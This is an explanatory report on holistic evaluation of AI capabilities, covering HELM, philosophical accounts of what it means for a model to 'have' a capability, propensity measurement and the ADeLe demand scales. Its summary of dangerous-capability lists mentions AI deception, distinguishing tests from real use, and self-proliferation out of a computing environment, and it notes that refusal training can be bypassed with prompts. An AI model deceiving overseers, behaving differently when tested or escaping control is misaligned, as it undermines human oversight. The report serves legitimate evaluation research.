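# Holistic Capability Evaluation of AI Systems: Breadth, Reliability and the Conditions of Misuse

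## Two ways to evaluate an AI system

Holistic capability evaluation measures how many kinds of task an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do, how consistently it does them, how well it performs when conditions change, and in which circumstances someone could plausibly misuse it. The usual alternative is a capability checklist, in which the evaluator names certain capabilities beforehand and records whether the system has each one. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, note that developers and regulators use capability tests to decide whether a system is safe to release, while organisations use them to judge whether it can take over a particular job.

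Suppose a company sells an AI system named Tern, which reads documents, searches the web and runs code. A tester gives Tern one hundred contracts to review and one hundred programs, each with a security flaw to find. The tester counts Tern as having a capability if it succeeds on at least half of the problems. Tern reviews 80 of the contracts correctly and finds the flaw in 55 of the programs, so the tester records only that it has both capabilities.

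A second tester runs every problem five times. The tester then repeats this with the contracts reworded without changing their meaning, and with the programs supplied only as text so that Tern cannot run them.

| | Reviewing contracts | Finding security flaws |
|---|---|---|
| Checklist answer (at least 50% solved) | Yes | Yes |
| Average share solved per attempt | 80% | 55% |
| Share solved on all five attempts | 45% | 20% |
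| Average share solved under changed conditions | 62% | 15% |

The second tester also tries Tern on eighteen other kinds of task, and Tern reaches the 50% mark on eleven of them. Finally, the tester gives Tern to novices and trained specialists. The novices find no more security flaws than novices with a search engine, but the specialists find them in half the time.

The second tester has produced a capability profile, a set of scores, one for each ability or property, that are not combined into a single number. Both testers are right about Tern. The second put in far more effort and learned that Tern gets 55 of the 100 contracts wrong at least once in five readings, which matters a good deal to a law firm that plans to let it work alone.

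### The vocabulary of testing

The model is the trained program at the centre of a product like Tern. It takes in text, and sometimes images or sound, and produces an output. The system is the model plus whatever is used with it, such as a web browser, a second model or a filter that blocks certain answers. Much of this surrounding software is part of the scaffold, which gives the model tools, memory and a way to work through a task step by step. The second tester changed the system but not the model when they took away Tern's ability to run code.

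*Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, warns that different hosting companies may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. A score therefore applies to a model in a particular set-up.

A benchmark is a fixed collection of test items (single questions or problems) with a rule for scoring them. The Network's guide calls this collection an "evaluation", but acknowledges that others often reserve that word for the whole testing activity. Accuracy, in its simplest form, is the proportion of outputs that are correct. NIST's *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a 2026 summary from the US standards agency, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the exact items in the test, from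 generalised accuracy, which is performance on the wider population of similar questions. Generalised accuracy carries more uncertainty because the test items are only a sample of that population.

An average also doesn't show how errors are distributed. NIST gives the example of two sets of puzzles on which a group of language models scored roughly 83%. One set has questions about small tables of data, and the other has questions about whether logical arguments are valid. The models were more consistent across repeated attempts at the same table question than at the same logic question, but their accuracy varied more from one table question to another than from one logic question to another.

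A threshold is a level, fixed in advance, that is used to turn a score into a decision. The first tester set it at 50%. If it had been 60%, Tern would have lost its second "yes" with no change in its abilities.

### The checklist and its if-then rule

The best-known early list of capabilities to check for dates from May 2023 and came from researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and a number of universities and institutes. Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, were concerned with harm on a very large scale, for instance tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. They named nine dangerous capabilities:

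- cyber-offence: finding flaws in software, exploiting them, and evading detection once inside a network
- deception: constructing believable falsehoods and keeping track of what to withhold
- persuasion and manipulation: shifting people's beliefs, or getting them to do things they otherwise would not
- political strategy: the planning an actor needs to gain and use political influence
- weapons acquisition: gaining access to weapons or helping to build them, including with usable instructions for a biological weapon
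- long-horizon planning: carrying out plans with many dependent steps and adapting them to obstacles
- AI development: building new AI systems, or making the people who build them much more productive
- situational awareness: telling training, testing and real use apart, and knowing facts about itself and its surroundings
- self-proliferation: breaking out of its computing environment, earning money, and renting computers on which to run more AI systems

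Most of these capabilities would help someone exert influence or threaten security. A few, such as situational awareness, would mainly help a system whose aims had gone wrong to escape human oversight. Shevlane and colleagues distinguished capability (what a model can do) from propensity (how it tends to behave) and asked for tests of both. They left out the risk that a model does an important job incompetently, because they thought existing tests of accuracy and robustness were the best way to address it. That choice partly explains why lists in this tradition include little about consistency. The researchers who compiled them were worried about what a model could do at its most capable.

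The 2023 list was looser than a strict checklist. The paper described it as non-exhaustive and favoured tests that cover a wide range of difficulty and give a numerical score where possible. The riskiest cases were expected to combine several capabilities. The paper recommended that developers treat a model as highly dangerous if its capability "profile" would be enough for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that its aims are wrong. Several entries also cover more than one skill. A model might find software flaws easily but be hopeless at evading detection, and a single "yes" or "no" for cyber-offence would not show the difference.

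The need to act on the results pushed evaluators towards yes-or-no answers. Shevlane and colleagues wanted worrying results to lead developers to delay or pause training, change their release plans, or tighten security. The Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) sets out the general form of such a rule: if a model has capability X (the tripwire), then the developer must have safeguards Y in place, and must hold back the model until they are.

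The worked example in that paper concerns chemical and biological weapons. The tripwire is the ability to advise a malicious person so well that the person has a substantial chance of making and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. Once a model has that ability, the developer may offer the model only in ways that would reliably stop a determined user from extracting the advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to get them. A developer who cannot do both should neither release the model nor keep it. The rule's appeal is partly political, because people who think the capability is imminent and people who think it will never arrive can sign the same commitment. The second group would expect to do little more than the testing.

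Finding out whether a model has reached the tripwire is harder than stating the rule. The ideal experiment would give determined people without expertise some basic equipment and the model, ask them to make the weapon, and compare them with a group who had no model. Nobody can run that experiment, so testers mostly use much easier tasks, such as questions about biology. If a model does worse on these than a person working without AI, it is unlikely to be a good adviser on the real task, provided that the testers made a serious effort at elicitation (the prompting, tools, training and effort that bring out a system's best performance). A high score is much less conclusive, because the real task is harder than the test. Developers can therefore leave a buffer and apply the safeguards when results suggest that the tripwire is near. A "yes" under this rule may mean only that testers can no longer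 show that the capability is far off.

By September 2024, when the Carnegie paper appeared, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published frameworks of roughly this kind, and sixteen companies had announced that they would write one. The three published frameworks have since been revised by their companies. The number of tests for single capabilities also grew. *FUSE* (2026), a proposal for a modular set of dangerous-capability tests, criticizes the closest earlier work for being tied to one vendor, covering one capability, or consisting of separate measurements that cannot be combined into one profile.

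### HELM and the meaning of "holistic"

The word "holistic" came into language model testing largely through HELM, a Stanford University project. In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models*, Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested 30 models from 12 organisations and said that a holistic evaluation has three elements.

Holistic evaluation first requires broad coverage and an open statement of what is missing. HELM measures coverage in scenarios, which are possible uses of a model, each defined by its task, subject area and language. It mapped the space of possible scenarios before choosing 16 core ones, so that readers could see the gaps. For example, all 16 were in English, and none dealt with medical or financial text.

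The second element is the use of several metrics for each scenario. HELM used seven: accuracy, calibration (whether a model's stated probabilities match how often it is right), robustness, fairness, bias, toxicity and efficiency. Its 16 scenarios and seven metrics make 112 pairs, of which HELM measured 98. Most of the other 14 pairs made no sense to measure. For example, toxicity cannot be scored on a task where the model writes nothing.

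The third is standardised conditions. Previously, developers each picked their own tests, and on average a model had results for only 17.9% of the core scenarios. Liang and colleagues raised that to 96% and gave every model the same kind of prompt, generally with five worked examples.

Each model received a grid of scores, which showed things that a table of accuracy alone would have hidden. One large model from Microsoft and NVIDIA answered questions about stories with 72.6% accuracy, the third-best result. When the team introduced small disturbances such as typing errors and counted the worst result for each question, the model's accuracy fell to 38.9%. Standardising the tests was difficult, however, because scores could depend heavily on the question format. A model from Meta scored 79.1% on a test of everyday reasoning when it rated each possible answer separately, but 30.2%, close to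 the score expected from guessing, when it was given all the answers together as in an exam. It is hard to say which format is fair, and the format that suited one model did not always suit another.

A grid also makes ranking difficult, since one model is usually better in some cells and worse in others. Liang and colleagues did not believe any single way of adding up the cells could suit everyone, but they acknowledged that single numbers are useful in practice and so many results could overwhelm a reader.

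HELM left out two things that matter for Tern. One is a measure of consistency across repeated runs. HELM ran its experiments three times, but varied only the worked examples in the prompt, to estimate the statistical noise in its scores. None of its seven metrics measured whether a model gives the same answer to the same question, and it listed "reliability" among the properties that nobody can measure without knowing the broader system around the model.

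The other omission is the circumstances of misuse. HELM tested whether models could write disinformation, such as headlines supporting a false claim. It also noted that propagandists can already hire staff or freelancers, so a model whose text needs heavy editing may save them little. But it did not measure whether the text changed anyone's mind, and it listed such studies as missing, together with tests for spam and fraud.

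### Four questions and a family of proposals

What HELM covers and what it omits together suggest four questions to ask about a system: how broad its abilities are, how reliable it is when someone repeats a task, how robust it is when wording, tools or surroundings change, and under what conditions someone could misuse it.

On breadth, the *ADELE technical blog* describes a method that fixes a moderate number of basic capabilities in advance, on the theory that all cognitive tasks draw on them to varying degrees. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) offers a "holistic performance profile" of twelve metrics for AI agents, which are systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions. Its definition of "reliability" includes robustness, predictability and safety as well as consistency. On misuse, *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*,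 from the Washington think tank CSIS, recommends that evaluators ask who the actor is, what tools that actor already has, and which bottleneck the model removes. Tern could remove the specialists' bottleneck, but the novices seem to have been stuck on something else.

Other proposals mainly address how to report results. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (2026) reports eight dimensions separately so that a strong result in one cannot hide a weak result in another.

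These approaches are related, but no body has combined them into one standard. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, from January 2026, says that consistent practices for AI evaluation "are only beginning to emerge". NIST's August draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), gives organisations a four-stage method for assembling their own assessment but contains no fixed test. The international guide covers automated tests of models but not tests of propensity. It refers readers elsewhere for the reliability of agents and for uplift, which is the difference a system makes to what a person can achieve compared with the tools they already have. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes a profile for a single industry and acknowledges that even this is far from established: institutions would have to use it repeatedly,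 find that it predicts something, and revise it when it fails.

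## What it means for a system to have a capability

Tern, the imaginary product from the opening example, found the flaw in 55% of programs when it could run them and in about 15% when it could only read them. People could reasonably disagree about whether Tern "can" find security flaws. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose, roughly, that a model has a capability if it would reliably succeed at the task if it "tried".

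Harding and Sharadin draw on an older debate about what people are able to do, in which "can" has at least two senses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) gives the example of a trained tennis player who has no racquet and is miles from a court. She has the general ability to serve but lacks the specific ability, which she would have at the service line with a racquet and ball. Harding and Sharadin mainly analyse general ability, although a company about to deploy a model often needs to know about the specific kind.

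### One question, one verdict

Suppose Kevin says he can tell Ming dynasty vases from forgeries. A tester could show him some vases and compare his verdicts with what experts know. Each vase is a query, and Kevin succeeds on it if his verdict is right. The tester also has to settle the background conditions, such as how good the lighting is, how long Kevin may look, and whether he may pick the vase up.

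Tests of language models have the same parts. If the ability is adding two-digit numbers, a query is a pair of those numbers. The background conditions include the wording of the prompt, the settings that control how the model picks each word, and any tools it can use. The queries also have to be a good test of the ability (the problem of construct validity). If all the tester's vases were from the Yuan dynasty, Kevin's results would be evidence about his ability with Ming vases only if the two kinds were similar enough.

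Harding and Sharadin start with a deliberately naive protocol. The tester picks one query and one set of background conditions, runs the model once, and concludes that it has the ability if and only if it succeeds. This protocol goes wrong in three ways, each of which leads to a requirement for a better account.

The first problem is luck, since Kevin might guess correctly about a single vase. Harding and Sharadin illustrate this with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which ignores its input and picks every token (a word or piece of a word) at random, with equal probability. UNIFORM has a tiny chance of giving the same answer as a real language model, but nobody would conclude from this that it can practise law. Under their reliability requirement, the more reliably a model succeeds, the stronger the evidence that it has the ability. They mean success across many different queries, which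 is separate from succeeding every time on the same query (pass^k). How much reliability is enough depends on the capability. A tester may be concerned if a model produces hate speech even once.

The naive protocol also treats every failure as a lack of ability. Kevin may fail because he is distracted or the room is dark, even though he still has his expertise. Linguists and psychologists call the underlying ability competence and the behaviour on a given occasion performance. The gap between them can be large in language models, which often do better when the prompt includes worked examples or asks for step-by-step reasoning. Researchers have also improved scores on a set of abstract pattern puzzles by changing how the text was divided into tokens. The model itself stayed the same in each case, so an account of capability should allow a model's score to change while its ability stays the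 same.

The last problem is that a system can give correct answers by coincidence, however many queries it is tested on. Kevin might classify hundreds of vases correctly because he has seen them all before and memorised the labels. Or he might be sorting them by how worn they look, in a collection where the forgeries happen to be the worn ones. Similarly, if a user tells a model to output 57 whatever the question is, and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer doesn't show whether the model can add.

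BERT, an early language model from Google, scored well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from a set of premises. Much of its success came from three simple shortcuts, such as accepting any conclusion that shared enough words with the premises. Its performance fell when researchers wrote examples on which the shortcuts gave the wrong answer.

### Adding "if it tried"

Harding and Sharadin think most machine-learning researchers work with what philosophers call the orthodox analysis of ability. On this analysis, a model can do X if there is some set of background conditions in which it reliably does X. Because success must be reliable, a lucky success doesn't count. A model that fails in poor conditions, such as dim lighting, can still have the ability if it reliably succeeds in other conditions. But the analysis doesn't rule out coincidental success. If a tester wrote the correct sum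 into every prompt and told the model to repeat it, the model would count as able to add.

Their remedy comes from the conditional analysis of human ability. On this analysis, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy states it, a person has the ability to do something if and only if they would do it if they tried. In Harding and Sharadin's version for models, a model can do X if and only if there is some set of background conditions in which the following holds reliably across queries: if the best explanation of the model's output is that it is directed at doing X, then the model succeeds at X.

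They call an output of this kind "trying" for convenience, without implying anything about whether the model has a will or intentions. The term applies if "it is adding" predicts the model's outputs better than "it is repeating a number" or "it is producing random text".

To find out, the tester changes the input and watches the output. An output counts as directed at X if it passes both parts of this test:

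- The output changes when the tester changes something that matters to X.
- The output stays the same when the tester changes something that doesn't matter to X.

If a model answers "What is 23 + 34?" by adding, its answer should change when 24 replaces 23, and should still be 57 when the question becomes "What is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model told to output 57 regardless fails the first test, since it gives the same answer for 24 + 34. Harding and Sharadin also consider a model told to output a random number between 50 and 60, which happens to produce 57. That model fails the second test, because its answer is likely to change when "plus" replaces the "+" sign.

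An output can pass both parts and still be wrong. If a model consistently gives 56 for 23 + 34 and 57 for 24 + 34, it is trying to add and failing.

In the full protocol, the tester runs many queries under several sets of background conditions. They then apply a test, chosen in advance, of whether the model was trying, and discard every output that fails it. If the model reliably succeeds on the remaining queries in at least one set of conditions, it has the ability. If very few queries remain, the tester should be wary of concluding anything.

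### Objections to the test of trying

The test is hard to apply to some tasks. In translation, for example, almost any change to the source text matters, so there may be nothing irrelevant to vary. It is also unclear how much a tester must reword a question to be sure that the model isn't recalling a memorised answer. No test of behaviour can separate two abilities that would always produce the same behaviour. Harding and Sharadin accept these limitations. They offer the test as one way to judge whether a model is trying, and expect that researchers will sometimes have to examine the model's internal computation instead.

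Discarding outputs can also hide inconsistency. Many models answer the same question differently when someone rewords it, which is usually considered a weakness. Under the test, however, an answer that changes with the wording doesn't count as an attempt, so it is left out of the results. Suppose a model answers 50 addition problems correctly under every wording and gives unstable answers to another 50. The tester would discard the unstable half and report perfect success on the rest. Harding and Sharadin's warning about small remainders helps a little, but 50 problems is not a small remainder. A tester who uses the protocol should at least report how many outputs they discarded and why, so that readers can tell whether a model refused or was inconsistent.

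### A model that refuses

Developers commonly train models with reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of outputs and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. After this training, a model will refuse most requests for harmful content such as hate speech. Harding and Sharadin argue that the training mostly leaves the ability to produce such content intact and changes how often the model tries. The training changes the model little compared with earlier training, a little further training undoes it, and users can get around it with the right prompt.

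Their account therefore treats a refusal as a query on which the model didn't try. Suppose a tester asks a model for 100 phishing emails (messages that trick people into giving away passwords). The model refuses 40 times and writes a convincing email in 54 of the 60 cases where it tries. A plain score would be 54%, but the 90% success rate when the model tries is a better guide to what a determined user could get out of it. The refusal rate is still worth reporting because it affects how often the model will do harm in ordinary use.

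The conditional analysis runs into trouble if refusal training works perfectly. Suppose a model never tries to produce hate speech, whatever anyone types. The model seems to have lost the ability, but if it would still succeed if it tried, then on the conditional analysis it can produce hate speech. Philosophers have known of this kind of counterexample since the 1960s. In one version, a person has such a severe phobia of red sweets that they can't even try to pick one up. They would succeed if they tried, but it seems wrong to say that they can do it. Some more recent theories define an ability as a disposition to succeed when one tries. Vetter and Jaster (2017), in *Dispositional accounts of abilities*, show that these theories share some of the conditional analysis's problems.

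Harding and Sharadin concede the point and mention a possible repair, which is to require that some action be practically available to the model such that, if the model tried that action, it would do X. For a model that only produces text, they suggest measuring availability by how probable the relevant outputs are. A model that gives hate speech almost no probability under any prompt would then lack the ability to produce it, which seems right. But someone has to decide how improbable an output must be to count as unavailable. The repair also makes what a model can do depend partly on what it is likely to do, and the conditional analysis was attractive largely because it kept the two separate.

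Evaluators don't have to resolve this, because a perfectly trained refuser is still hypothetical. With real models, evaluators can ask how much effort it takes to get past the refusals.

### A model that has memorised the answers

GPT-4 did well on a well-known set of cause-and-effect pairs used to test causal reasoning, but the researchers who ran the test then showed that the model had largely memorised the set. On Harding and Sharadin's account, the high score is not evidence of causal reasoning, because the best explanation of the answers is that the model was repeating its training data. A model that only repeats its training data should fail on new pairs. If the developer keeps the training data private, a tester can check for memorisation by showing the model part of a test item and seeing whether it completes the rest.

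Memorisation isn't always a defect, though. Kevin could be very useful to an auctioneer who handles only vases Kevin has already seen. He would lack the general ability to spot forgeries but have a specific ability in that job, the reverse of the tennis player without a racquet. Similarly, a company may not mind that its customer-service model has memorised the answers to a fixed menu of questions, but it should mind a great deal if customers can ask anything they like.

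### A model that needs a particular tool

Tern's drop from 55% to 15% raises the question of where the model ends. Harding and Sharadin draw the boundary tightly. For them, the model is only the mathematical function that takes in a list of tokens and gives a score to each possible next token. Everything else, including Tern's ability to run code, belongs to the background conditions. A model needs only one set of conditions in which it reliably succeeds, so if some tool makes it reliable, it has the ability. (Whether 55% is reliable enough is another matter.)

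They also say that the choice of boundary is largely a convention. If every test uses the same software around the model, it makes sense to count that software as part of the model. When the scaffold becomes very complex, for instance by chaining many model calls, they think it is better to say that the developer has built a new model.

The convention can matter in practice. Suppose one of Tern's tools is a commercial scanner that finds security flaws by itself, and Tern merely passes on the scanner's report. Tern would pass the test of trying, because its output would change whenever the flaw changed and stay the same when the tester reworded the request. But it would be misleading to say that the model inside Tern can find security flaws. It is safer to make the claim about the whole system and report what happened when the tester removed the tools.

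Drawing the system's boundary more widely can also remove an ability. If a filter blocks every harmful output before a user sees it, the system of model and filter lacks the harmful ability, but the model on its own still has it. Someone who steals the model can therefore use it without the filter. Harding and Sharadin add that a claim about a model differs from a claim about its users. Inexperienced programmers might be able to make malicious software with a model's help even if the model can't make it alone.

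### Why a failed test proves little

To say that a system has a capability is to say that it can succeed at a task under *some* suitable conditions. Success under one set of conditions is enough to show this, provided that it wasn't a coincidence. A failure only rules out the conditions that the tester tried, so to show that a model lacks a capability, the tester would have to make it plausible that no other prompt, tool or setting would have worked.

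Psychologists have long faced the problem that infants and animals can fail a test because of poor memory or clumsy movements, even when they have the ability being tested. *Language Models as Models of Language* (2024) describes a similar problem in tests of grammar. Researchers get different results when they ask a model whether a sentence is grammatical than when they examine the probabilities it assigns to sentences, probably because answering an explicit question makes demands that have little to do with grammar. The paper also warns against the opposite mistake of crediting a model with an ability when it scored highly by using shallow shortcuts.

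Sometimes a direct request is enough to elicit a capability. The exploratory part of *Learned but Not Expressed* (2026) tested three models with explicit requests for solutions that break ordinary cause and effect, such as supernatural ones. The models produced such solutions in 80–87% of trials, with 30 trials per model. These small, unregistered trials were enough to show that the ability was present but not to compare the models.

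Harding and Sharadin's distinction between trying and succeeding is useful for harder tasks, which need more work. Worked examples in a prompt can help get a model to try by showing it which task to do. Asking for step-by-step reasoning raises the chance that it succeeds once it tries. A tester who sees a model fail should therefore look at the outputs before changing anything. If the model has misunderstood or refused the task, more reasoning time may not help.

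Good elicitation also differs between models. HELM standardised its prompts partly because it treats prompts as something users control. Harding and Sharadin object that the same conditions can hold some models back more than others, just as a dim room hinders a person with poor eyesight more than someone who sees well. They would look for the best conditions for each model and compare the models under those conditions. HELM's method gives a buyer a rough idea of what to expect from a model without special effort, while Harding and Sharadin's is more suitable for finding out what a model could do when used skilfully.

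Testers searching for better prompts should not use ones that give away the answer, and the test of trying helps to catch these. When the question is about a particular product, the tester should vary only what its users can vary, which for a chatbot on a website is usually just the prompt.

Testers can also train the model a little on the task. If it then succeeds after very little training compared with its original training, this is indirect evidence that it already had the ability. Harding and Sharadin suggest that the amount of computing needed could measure how hard the ability is to bring out. The evidence is indirect because training, strictly speaking, produces a new model, and because enough training would teach the ability instead of revealing it, with no sharp line between the two. Testers who report that a model can't do something should list the prompts, tools and training they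 tried, because readers can't judge the result without them.

### What a score says about ability

So far we have treated a capability as something that a model has or lacks, but most tests produce a number. Jo and Wilson (2026) argue in *Position* that anyone who reads a test score as a measure of capability is relying on a theory of what capability is, usually without saying so.

Classical test theory, the usual and simplest theory of test scores, treats a score as the true score plus random error. The tester averages the results over all the questions, weighting each equally, and expects the errors to cancel out.

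Item response theory, which is common in standardised exams, treats ability as a hidden quantity that the tester infers from which questions the test-taker got right. Its standard formula for the probability of a correct answer is:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. If ability equals difficulty, the probability of success is 50%. With a = 1, a test-taker whose ability is two points above the difficulty has an 88% chance of success, and one who is two points below has a 12% chance. The probability always rises with ability.

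Under item response theory, two models with the same accuracy can have different abilities, depending on which questions they got right. Jo and Wilson applied several theories to the results of seven small open models on eight tasks. Averages and item response theory ranked the models in mostly the same order. But one model had the same accuracy on a word-category task and a sarcasm task, and a lower inferred ability on sarcasm, because the word-category questions were harder.

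The theories disagreed more when they were used to infer separate skills. Under one theory, only weak social reasoning could explain the models' poor results on movie recommendations, so their social reasoning scores were low. Another theory included world knowledge as a separate skill, which could explain some of the poor results, so the same answers produced markedly higher scores for social reasoning.

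Jo and Wilson also doubt that a model's errors are random in the way that these theories assume. Changes in wording, settings or earlier conversation can push a model's results consistently in one direction. Most benchmarks have only one wording per question, often from the same group of writers, so averaging over the questions may not remove the effect. They recommend that evaluators publish an "Evaluation Card", which explains:

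- what a higher score is supposed to mean
- whether the tasks draw on separate skills, and which ones
- which sources of variation the evaluator averaged over, and which they held fixed
- whether the conclusions hold up under another plausible theory

Some researchers would say that benchmarks are quick engineering tools and don't need a theory. Others care mainly about whether a score predicts what happens in real use. Jo and Wilson don't reject either view, but they think that unstated assumptions cause trouble once people reuse a score for another purpose. That seems right, since a regulator who takes a score as proof that a model lacks a dangerous skill needs an Evaluation Card, even if an engineer who uses the same score to compare two versions of the model every day does not.

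### Capability and propensity

A model that can write phishing emails may have little propensity to do so. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) point out in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* that capability and propensity also affect success differently. More capability doesn't make a model worse at a task, but a propensity that is too weak or too strong can.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30, and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A model that is too averse to risk will take the $10, and an extremely reckless one will go for the $500. They place risk aversion on a scale from about −3 (reckless) to +3 (very cautious), and a model between −3 and 1 will choose correctly on this question. The range extends further towards recklessness because the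 safe option is only slightly worse than the best one, so even a modest preference for safety can lead to the wrong answer.

To describe this, they multiply two logistic curves, one that rises and one that falls:

P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here σ is the logistic function from the previous formula, σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). θ is now the model's propensity, l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the question, and a sets how steep the sides of the resulting hill-shaped curve are. The final version replaces a with a′ = a + e^(1/r) − 1, where r is half the width of the range, and sets A = 1/σ(a′r)². These adjustments make the curve peak at exactly 1 and keep the probability at the two limits close to 50%, even when the range is narrow.

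For the question about money, with a = 1, the formula gives the following chances of choosing the best option:

| Risk aversion (θ) | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| −3 | 54% |
| −1 | 100% |
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 54% |
| 3 | 4% |

If the upper limit goes to infinity, the falling curve disappears and only the ordinary capability formula is left. Capability is therefore a special case with no upper limit.

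Romero-Alvarado and colleagues wrote scales for four propensities: risk aversion, introversion, a preference for red over blue, and "ultracrepidarianism", the habit of giving opinions on things one knows nothing about. They assembled 1,412 multiple-choice questions that were easy enough for mistakes to come mostly from propensity, and had GPT-4.1 estimate the suitable range for each. They tested twelve models without special instructions and with instructions that pushed them towards one end of a scale.

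The models differed a lot by default. On risk aversion, Llama 3.2 scored −2.79, which is very reckless, while its larger relative Llama 3.3 scored 0.78. Instructions usually shifted a model's propensities as intended. In most cases the correlation between the requested and measured propensities was at least 0.9. Exceptions included a Nemotron model whose introversion barely followed the instructions (0.12). A few sentences in a prompt could therefore change how a model behaved without changing the underlying model, so on Harding and Sharadin's account its capabilities stayed the same.

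The researchers also checked whether propensities help predict a model's mistakes. They trained classifiers to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, first from 18 ratings of the abilities and knowledge the question demands (the kind used to build ability profiles), and then from those ratings plus ratings for propensities. They measured the classifiers' accuracy with AUROC, the probability that a classifier ranks a randomly chosen success above a randomly chosen failure. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

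On 360 questions, half of which had no answer in the accompanying text, adding the propensity ratings usually improved AUROC by 0.02 or 0.03, although for some models it made no difference or slightly lowered it. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then used six existing benchmarks that nobody had designed with propensities in mind, including questions from law-school and civil-service exams. The ratings added almost nothing (0.0015, p = 0.38) when the classifiers had already seen other questions from the same benchmarks. On a benchmark they hadn't seen, the average gain was 0.019 (p = 0.0068), with improvements for ten of the twelve models.

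These gains are real but small. The classifiers also used ratings of the questions rather than the models' propensity scores, so the experiment only indirectly tests whether a score measured on one benchmark carries over to another. Propensities may have little effect on how models answer exam questions. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues expect them to matter more in long tasks where a model acts on its own or deals with other people, but they haven't yet tested this.

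## Breadth of ability

Tern reached the 50% mark on eleven of the eighteen extra kinds of task that the second tester tried. As a measure of breadth, the range of different kinds of task at which a system performs at a given level, this count depends on how the tester divided up the tasks. Suppose six of the eleven involved pulling facts out of paperwork such as invoices, insurance policies and tax forms. A tester who counted these six as one kind would report that the same system passed six of thirteen, or fewer than half.

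Adding more benchmarks doesn't solve the problem, because a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it tests. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi et al., 2026) compares four benchmarks presented as tests of reasoning. One small DeepSeek model scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on them. The average is 56%, but a fifth benchmark could move it up or down depending on how hard its questions were.

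Zhou and colleagues compare tasks by the abilities they require, and treat two abilities as distinct if many tasks could conceivably need a lot of one and little of the other. In the Sally–Anne test, for example, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out that Sally will look in the basket takes social understanding but no arithmetic. A puzzle about what follows if all A are B and no C are D takes logic but no social understanding. By this criterion, logic and social understanding are distinct even if every existing model that is good at one is also good at the other.

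### How ADeLe rates a question

The ADeLe method (short for "annotated demand levels") rates every question on 18 scales. Each scale has a rubric that describes every level and gives three example questions for each.

| Type of demand | Scales |
|---|---|
| General abilities (11) | attention and scanning; verbal comprehension; verbal expression; learning and abstraction; identifying relevant information; critical thinking; knowing what one does and doesn't know; understanding other minds; logical reasoning; quantitative reasoning; spatial and physical reasoning |
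| Knowledge (5) | applied sciences; everyday life; formal sciences; natural sciences; social sciences and humanities |
| Other sources of difficulty (2) | atypicality; volume |

Atypicality is how unlikely the question is to have appeared online or in textbooks, which matters because a model may have memorised a familiar one. Volume reflects how long a competent person would need to answer. Ten simple additions marked as a single question are harder than one addition, because one mistake makes the whole answer wrong, but they don't require better arithmetic. A separate score records how hard the answer is to guess, which is 75% for a multiple-choice question with four options.

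The scales run from 0 (the question doesn't require the ability at all) to 5+ (very high). For knowledge, levels 1 to 5 correspond roughly to elementary, middle, high-school, undergraduate and graduate education. Zhou and colleagues used education statistics to estimate that about one person in 10^(l−1) could answer a question at level l, and they applied the same rule of thumb to the other scales. Nearly everyone should manage a level-1 question, about one person in a hundred a level-3 question, and one in 10,000 a level-5 question. Using the same rule should make a 4 in logic comparable with a 4 in natural science, but nobody has yet calibrated the levels by testing people, so comparisons between scales are provisional.

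The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, mostly from papers at 2024 AI conferences. The team sampled up to 500 questions per task and removed those with doubtful answers, unclear wording or unreliable grading, which left 16,108 of the original 21,996. OpenAI's GPT-4o rated each question on each scale, producing 289,944 ratings. About a third of the questions come from a single benchmark, MMLU-Pro, which covers fourteen academic and professional subjects, according to the task list in the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence's *ADeLe v1.0*.

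### From ratings to an ability profile

To measure a model's ability on one scale, the tester looks at how its success rate falls as the demand rises. A hard chemistry question may also need difficult logic, so a model can fail it for reasons other than chemistry. At each level, the tester therefore keeps only the questions on which no other demand is higher than the one under study. The tester then fits a logistic curve to the success rates. The model's ability is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, as in item response theory.

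For knowledge of natural science, this procedure kept 3,785 of the questions. Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, answered 62% of them correctly, and its ability was 4.3. Adding 500 copies of every level-5 question would lower the model's accuracy to below 40% but leave its ability at 4.3, because the curve depends on the success rate at each level and not on the number of questions. The ability also does not depend on which other models the tester includes, whereas in item response theory a new group of test-takers can change everyone's scores.

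The fitting method adds an invented point at level 20, where it assumes every model fails, and gives that point half of the total weight. Because the rubrics stop at 5+, an estimated ability above 5 is partly a product of this assumption.

An earlier version of the paper, which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) released under the same title, gives a simple example with four abilities:

| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
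|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's ability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Question's demand | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

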